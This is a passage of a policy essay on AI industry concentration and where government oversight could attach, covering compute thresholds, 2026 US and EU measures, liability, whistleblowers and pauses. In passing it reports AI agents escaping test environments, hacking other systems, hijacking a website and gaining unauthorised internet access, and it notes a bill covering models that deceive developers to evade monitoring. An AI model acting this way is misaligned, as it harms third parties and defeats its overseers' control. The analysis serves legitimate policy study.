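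These measures are one bloc acting against another. A government has far more direct power over a company in its own territory, through taxes, regulation and the police. It may also become a part-owner. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company to ease political pressure (Wang, 2026, *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*).

Intervention would not necessarily leave more developers in the industry, because a government might take over the leader or merge several developers into one national project. Automation could make a takeover easier, because the government would need to persuade far fewer researchers to stay.

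### One author's probabilities

Few people have estimated the probability of the most extreme outcome. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there is only a 50 percent chance that both conditions hold, the probability of reaching this outcome that way is about 12 percent.

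The estimates have wide ranges. They combine the author's intuitions with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, so they are best read as one informed person's judgement.

More than half of the estimated risk comes from routes in which a president, prime minister or dictator takes part. The author, nonplus, gives the most weight to two of these, an autocratic country pulling ahead of democratic ones in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8 percent. nonplus considers them less likely mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could see the danger coming and has the means to stop it.

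That judgement is why the figure for companies is low. The figure would be too low if a developer could keep its strongest system secret, or if officials relied on the developer's AI to tell them whether there was a problem. Using AI widely and early could help governments notice the danger, or it could make them more dependent on the company that supplies the AI.

The 8 percent is also not the probability that one developer will dominate the AI industry. A company could monopolize frontier models without breaking the law, and a head of government could gain control through several competing developers without reducing their number.

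### If pretraining stopped improving

If larger pretraining runs stopped producing better models, many more companies could reach the frontier, because it would stop advancing while they caught up.

If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a company with a hundredth of the leader's training compute could match a fixed target after roughly 14 to 20 months. This agrees with what happened to the original GPT-4. It was released in March 2023, and 14 companies had passed it about 18 months later.

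The scenario assumes that followers keep finding savings after the leader stops improving. They might not if the same obstacle blocks both kinds of progress, or if the savings came mainly from copying the leader's newer methods. The scenario also assumes that nothing else replaces pretraining as a source of advantage, but a leader could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning or use private data from its customers to make better products.

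There is no sign of such a plateau at the end of 2026, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling unusually fast. If a plateau came, competition would probably look much as Narayanan and Kapur describe, with cheap models and companies competing for customers. Automated research would matter less, since most companies could rent or download agents about as good as the leader's. A plateau would also weaken the case for spending so much on compute, which could start a financial crisis.

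### If the money ran out

A financial bust could concentrate the industry even if no developer made a technical breakthrough. Independent developers have promised suppliers enormous sums, but many of their customers can leave at short notice. If revenue fell and investors stopped funding them, these developers might have to sell their models, data and contracts, most likely to large technology companies with profits from advertising, shopping or ordinary cloud services.

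Telecoms offers a precedent. In the late 1990s, companies built far more fibre-optic capacity than anyone needed, and the crash that followed wiped out about $2 trillion of stock-market value, according to Narayanan and Kapur. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 and later became part of Verizon. SBC bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

Competition law might not prevent similar mergers in AI. The American "failing firm" defence may allow a company to buy a rival that would otherwise close, if the rival has looked for a less harmful buyer and found none. Regulators usually interpret this exception narrowly, but it becomes more relevant when several companies are failing at once.

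Consolidation depends on the bust hurting developers much more than their potential buyers. That is uncertain, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft own large stakes in the developers and have spent heavily on data centres to serve them. If those stakes lost their value and the developers stopped renting the data centres, the three companies might cut spending rather than buy a developer. Anthropic also had nearly twice the cash in September that it needed to cover the following year's commitments, so a short downturn might not force it to sell.

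Automated research makes a failing developer more attractive to buy, because the agents that do much of its research cannot resign after the sale.

But a bust would also make compute cheaper, just as the telecoms crash made fibre cheaper for later internet companies. Data centres built for a bankrupt developer would need new tenants, and their owners might accept almost any rent that covered electricity and maintenance. A small developer that had avoided long contracts could then afford far more experiments, unless the largest companies bought the machines first.

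## Where oversight can attach under each industry structure

Governments will have to decide where to apply their rules, whoever ends up owning the inputs to AI research. The easiest place is an oversight chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers or controllers that rules applied there reach the whole industry. Anyone with satellite pictures and electricity records can find a large data centre, but outsiders can see a research agent that never leaves its developer's computers only if the developer gives them access. Governments made several attempts at oversight in 2026, some of them hurried, and most started at the point where a developer releases a model.

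### Chips, data centres and cloud contracts

If the owners of compute come to own the rest of the industry, regulators can oversee it through hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that computing hardware is a physical good that authorities can identify, count and track. A chip in one laboratory isn't available to another, so a supplier can shut a customer out by refusing to ship, whereas anyone with a copy of data or an algorithm can share it and still keep it. The chip supply chain also has bottlenecks, the tightest of which is lithography.

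A regulator can estimate what a company can train by counting its chips. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. If it achieves 40 percent of that, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 10,000 such chips would need 290 days, and one with 100,000 would need 29. OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025 could have finished the run in less than two days if they had done nothing else.

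The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which officials could raise but not lower. But the compute needed to match an existing model falls quickly. At the rates estimated earlier, a rival might match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations a year later using between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 6.3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. A thousand H100s could do that in roughly 50 to 180 days. The bill counts the compute used for a model's original training and later fine-tuning, but doesn't mention the compute used for a stronger model whose outputs the developer distilled.

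There is still a case for a compute threshold that only rises. Leaders benefit from the same efficiency gains, so the most capable models will continue to need scarce hardware. By the time a small cluster can match one of these models, everyone else will have had a year to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws such a model can find. The argument depends on how well they prepare.

Automated research poses a different problem for compute thresholds, because an agent may run ten thousand small experiments, each far below 10²⁶ operations. To track this research, a regulator would have to measure all the compute a developer uses over a month or a year, across all models.

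Someone also has to keep counting chips after they are sold. In the first week of December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Earlier in the year he had told Bloomberg that he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, a claim Senator Elizabeth Warren disputes.

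Cloud contracts could fill part of this gap. Anthropic's cloud suppliers know how much capacity it uses because they bill it, and a government could make them report their largest customers. Google's researchers can use Google's own chips without such a contract, so vertical integration leaves a regulator with fewer records to request. Shareholdings also make supplier reports less reliable, since Amazon owns part of Anthropic and could lose a lot of money if its report got Anthropic into trouble.

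### Rules that begin at release

If automated research labour is the asset that drives integration, the critical moment for oversight is before release, when a developer's own staff and agents start to use a new model. Most of the 2026 measures start to apply only later.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Just Security noted that the order cites no law that would allow compulsory licensing, and predicted the courts would quickly block any attempt at it. On 12 June the Commerce Department then used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).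 The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the wider public lost access too.

Later that month OpenAI, under pressure from the White House, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both concluded that the voluntary scheme was licensing in practice, though the two think tanks seldom agree. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it.

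An informal system like this depends on a concentrated industry, because officials can't manage three hundred companies by phone the way they can manage three that each have a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington.

Export controls also give the government much more control over customers than over research. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. An order could therefore disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers, but it would do little to restrict how American staff and the agents they direct use the same model.

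OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a separate White House accord on 29 September that could extend oversight further inside the companies. Each has until 31 December to set up an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding and carries no penalties, and what the auditors see will depend on what the companies agree to show them. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of the industry's compute, did not sign.

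The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). But the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

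The dispute matters for automated research in general. The Act's preamble indicates that the rules for models don't apply to a model that its owner uses only for internal processes, provided these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. One could argue that an agent that designs next year's commercial model is essential to a product, or that it is simply doing research. On the second reading, the EU could not inspect the agent until its owner began selling it or something built on it.

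### Rules that reach inside the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of that use. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. But developers write the summaries themselves, so the state depends heavily on what they choose to assess.

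The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. In the July text, a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to third parties, but large developers must publish a safety framework that also explains how they decide whether to use a model internally. An outside auditor would check every year that they follow the framework. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which the June draft left out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The government could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes.

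Under the July text, a developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. This leaves a gap for automated research, because a company that was funded entirely by investors, sold nothing and used its agents only to improve its own models would not have to publish a framework, however capable those models were.

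Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. His bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a developer could put off seeking approval by keeping the model in-house.

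Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit the speed of capability growth or the inputs to frontier model development, and require meaningful human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs could also apply to research compute, which thresholds for individual models don't cover.

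The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would not apply for 18 months. If research agents keep doubling their experimental efficiency every three months, the rate TasteVal found, they will be 64 times as efficient by then.

| Measure | Stage it touches | Does it cover internal use? | Status in early December 2026 |
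|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control order | Customers' access | Mainly through foreign staff | Over; both models returned on 1 July |
| US executive order | Up to 30 days before release | Unclear, because the framework is secret | In force |
| White House accord | Monitoring teams and outside audits | Depends on the auditors' access | Nonbinding; first deadline 31 December |
| EU AI Act | Models on the European market | In dispute | In force; investigations reportedly close |
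| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes, through companies' own assessments | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks and outside assessment | Yes in the July text, through the framework | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Not through the approval requirement | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before any deployment | Yes | Discussion draft |

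Congress has been slow to act on AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Two developers have set their own checkpoints. OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. On TasteVal's trend, an agent two weeks older is about 10 percent less efficient with experiments, so Anthropic loses little by waiting. An inspector could use those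 two weeks to test the model.

### What an inspector could check about data

Data is the hardest of the three assets to control. Nobody can count copies of a dataset from outside, and deleting one copy leaves the others in place. An inspector can still examine where data came from and who has used it. For research records, the inspector can check the logs of what agents tried and what resulted, the list of people and systems with access, and the sources of the training environments. Licensed data can also be traced, since a hospital group that sells its files to a developer has a contract and a duty to protect its patients.

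The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Such a summary helps a publisher find out whether a developer used its books, but it would not show whether the developer's agents had started to improve themselves. Research logs would be far more useful for that, but developers guard them closely because the logs would also help a rival.

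Competition policy would conflict with safety oversight here. If one developer's research records gave it a lasting advantage, the usual remedy would be to make it share them. That would add competitors, but it would also spread the means of automating AI research to companies with weaker security. A regulator worried about safety might prefer the records to stay in one well-guarded place, and the developer would agree because this would preserve its advantage.

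### If the industry fragments

If there were dozens of capable developers, a government could not place evaluators in all of them. It could still control the stages that remain concentrated, such as chipmaking, which would have only a few suppliers however many companies trained models. It could also require companies that host open-weight models to vet their customers, and hold users responsible for what their agents do.

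Some oversight tools would not work on models whose weights have been published. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Developers can do this for models running on computers they control, but not for copies that other people have downloaded. If applied strictly, such a rule would stop developers from publishing their strongest models' weights, which would remove newcomers' main alternative to renting access to a leading developer's models.

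Liability is the most flexible tool that remains, because the government doesn't need to know in advance who is dangerous. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal, treats liability for severe harms as the backstop that would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, and warns that turning the principle into a workable standard is the hardest part. This is even harder with small developers, because a company worth $20 million that causes $1 billion of damage can pay at most 2 percent of it before going bankrupt. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does much less to make it careful. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers might refuse to cover small companies or charge more than they could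 afford.

### When there are fewer people to object

Even without a law, a developer's staff can act as a check on it by refusing orders, resigning, or telling a regulator or journalist what they have seen. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped bring Sam Altman back by threatening to resign. A company that automates its research has fewer employees who could act as this kind of check.

Suppose that each employee who knows about a dangerous decision has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is

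1 − 0.99^*n*,

where *n* is the number who know. With a thousand employees the secret is almost certain to come out. With a hundred the chance is 63 percent, and with ten it is about 10 percent. Real employees influence one another, and large companies restrict who knows what, so the figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Recent events suggest that outsiders still depend on such people. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had kept quiet for weeks after learning that the company's agents had hijacked a German website. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff were also "deeply concerned" about how hard the new GPT-6 Astra was to monitor. The draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have made protection from retaliation a national standard, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently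 Asked Questions* (2026). Such protection helps the employees who remain, but it can't replace those a company no longer hires.

Automation could also strengthen the check. The same cheap automated labour that runs experiments could read every code change, audit decisions and flag problems, which no human team has time to do. And if people become more productive, a company may find it worthwhile to employ more of them in oversight, at least for a while.

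How well AI agents can audit a developer depends on who controls them. A thousand copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, so as a check they probably count for little more than one employee. If the developer runs the agents itself, its leaders also decide what the agents read and to whom they report. An outside auditor using agents from a different developer would be a much better check. That would require at least two developers with strong models, and the audited company would have to give a rival's software access to its secrets.

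### Rules that change the number of developers

A rule written for one industry structure can change that structure. Safety requirements are partly a fixed cost, because a small developer needs much the same tests, lawyers and security as a large one. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 percent of its annualized third-quarter revenue on it, while a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would spend half.

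The July text of the FRONTIER Act softens this by sorting developers into tiers. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an assessment by a government-licensed verification organisation. Because the tiers include affiliates, a large developer could not avoid the requirement by splitting up. But a company close to a threshold would have a new reason to sell itself to one already above it, which has already paid for a compliance department.

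Rules that apply only when a model is released favour the leading companies, whose staff can use a new model before then while newcomers rent an older one. Such rules may also help foreign developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (June 2026) warned that limits on American releases could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Several of those rivals publish their models' weights, so the limits might fragment the market for AI models while leaving the strongest research agents with a few American companies.

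Large developers also help to write the rules that govern them. Anthropic had circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and in October safety advocates attacked it as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the bill would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now, and could forestall stronger laws. Anthropic then promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The episode doesn't fit the usual theory about barriers to entry, in which economists suspect incumbents of wanting strict regulation that newcomers can't afford.

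### Who gains from a pause

Critics of a slowdown worry that slowing development at the largest AI companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up (Allyn, September 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Whether it would depends on which companies stop and what work they stop doing.

If the leaders alone stopped all their work, followers would narrow the gap. An open-weight developer four months behind would be two and a half months behind after a six-week pause. If every company had to stop, the ranking would freeze. A ban on new training runs above some size would keep out any company that had not already trained at that scale. The critics are right about the last two cases.

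The pauses of 2026 were voluntary and partial. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, and later shelved a release that fell short in alignment tests. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) models the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A pause that slows the leader so little gives followers hardly any time to catch up.

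Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improve, which could widen the gap. Its own researchers can use a new model for capabilities research after two weeks, while outsiders must wait until the filters are ready. On TasteVal's trend, a three-month wait would leave a company that relies on rented agents with half of Anthropic's experimental efficiency. The filters may be necessary, but the delay affects a newcomer just as it would if Anthropic had withheld the model for commercial reasons.

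### When rivals agree to slow down

A developer can pause on its own without breaking competition law. Agreeing with its rivals to pause is much riskier, because American and European law treat a joint limit on output or innovation as a serious offence. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

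Those agreements made the public less safe, while AI developers would say that theirs made the public safer. American courts have not been receptive to that defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Supreme Court ruled that the engineers had to take that argument to Congress.

Developers may also hesitate to exchange the information that a joint pause would require. Pretraining loss, one proposed basis for shared limits, reveals how far ahead a company is. Publishing the figures is legally safer than sharing them privately with two rivals.

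Governments can remove most of this difficulty. The growth limits in the SAFE AI Act would not be an agreement between developers, because a regulator would impose them on every developer. They would therefore achieve lawfully what the companies could not arrange among themselves without legal risk. Congress could also exempt narrow safety agreements from competition law. The White House accord offers weaker protection, because a president's signature does not by itself make an agreement between competitors legal.

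### A few visible developers or many that check one another

A few developers are easier to oversee than many. With roughly five frontier labs, the Institute for Security and Technology argues, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a system of private assessors built from scratch. One reason, suggested by Williamson's theory, is that a private assessor has to learn each developer's systems in detail and, with only five possible clients, can't easily replace one it offends. But the institute adds that the testing agency's capacity limits how effective a government testing requirement can be. If each developer needed 20 evaluators, the agency would need 100 for five developers and 1,000 for fifty, and it would be competing with the developers to hire them.

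More developers also means a greater chance that at least one is careless. If each developer independently had a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10 percent with five developers and 64 percent with fifty. Most of the fifty would presumably have weaker systems, so their accidents should do less damage.

A single developer, however, has no rival whose results would expose a false claim about its safety, and its staff have no comparable employer to move to. Its regulator may come to depend on it for expertise and for the AI needed to test its models. A government that controlled the developer could also misuse it, with little to stop either of them. Having two or three developers of similar strength would reduce all of these dangers without making inspection much harder.

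Regulators could avoid part of the trade-off by applying rules to compute, which already has few suppliers, and leaving the number of developers to the market. Chip suppliers could report large buyers, data centres could meter compute use, and only developers above a set amount of compute would have to admit evaluators. The system would miss developers that learned to do a great deal with few chips, and it would give a few governments a lot of power. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, would have as much say over the hardware as the United States has over the models.
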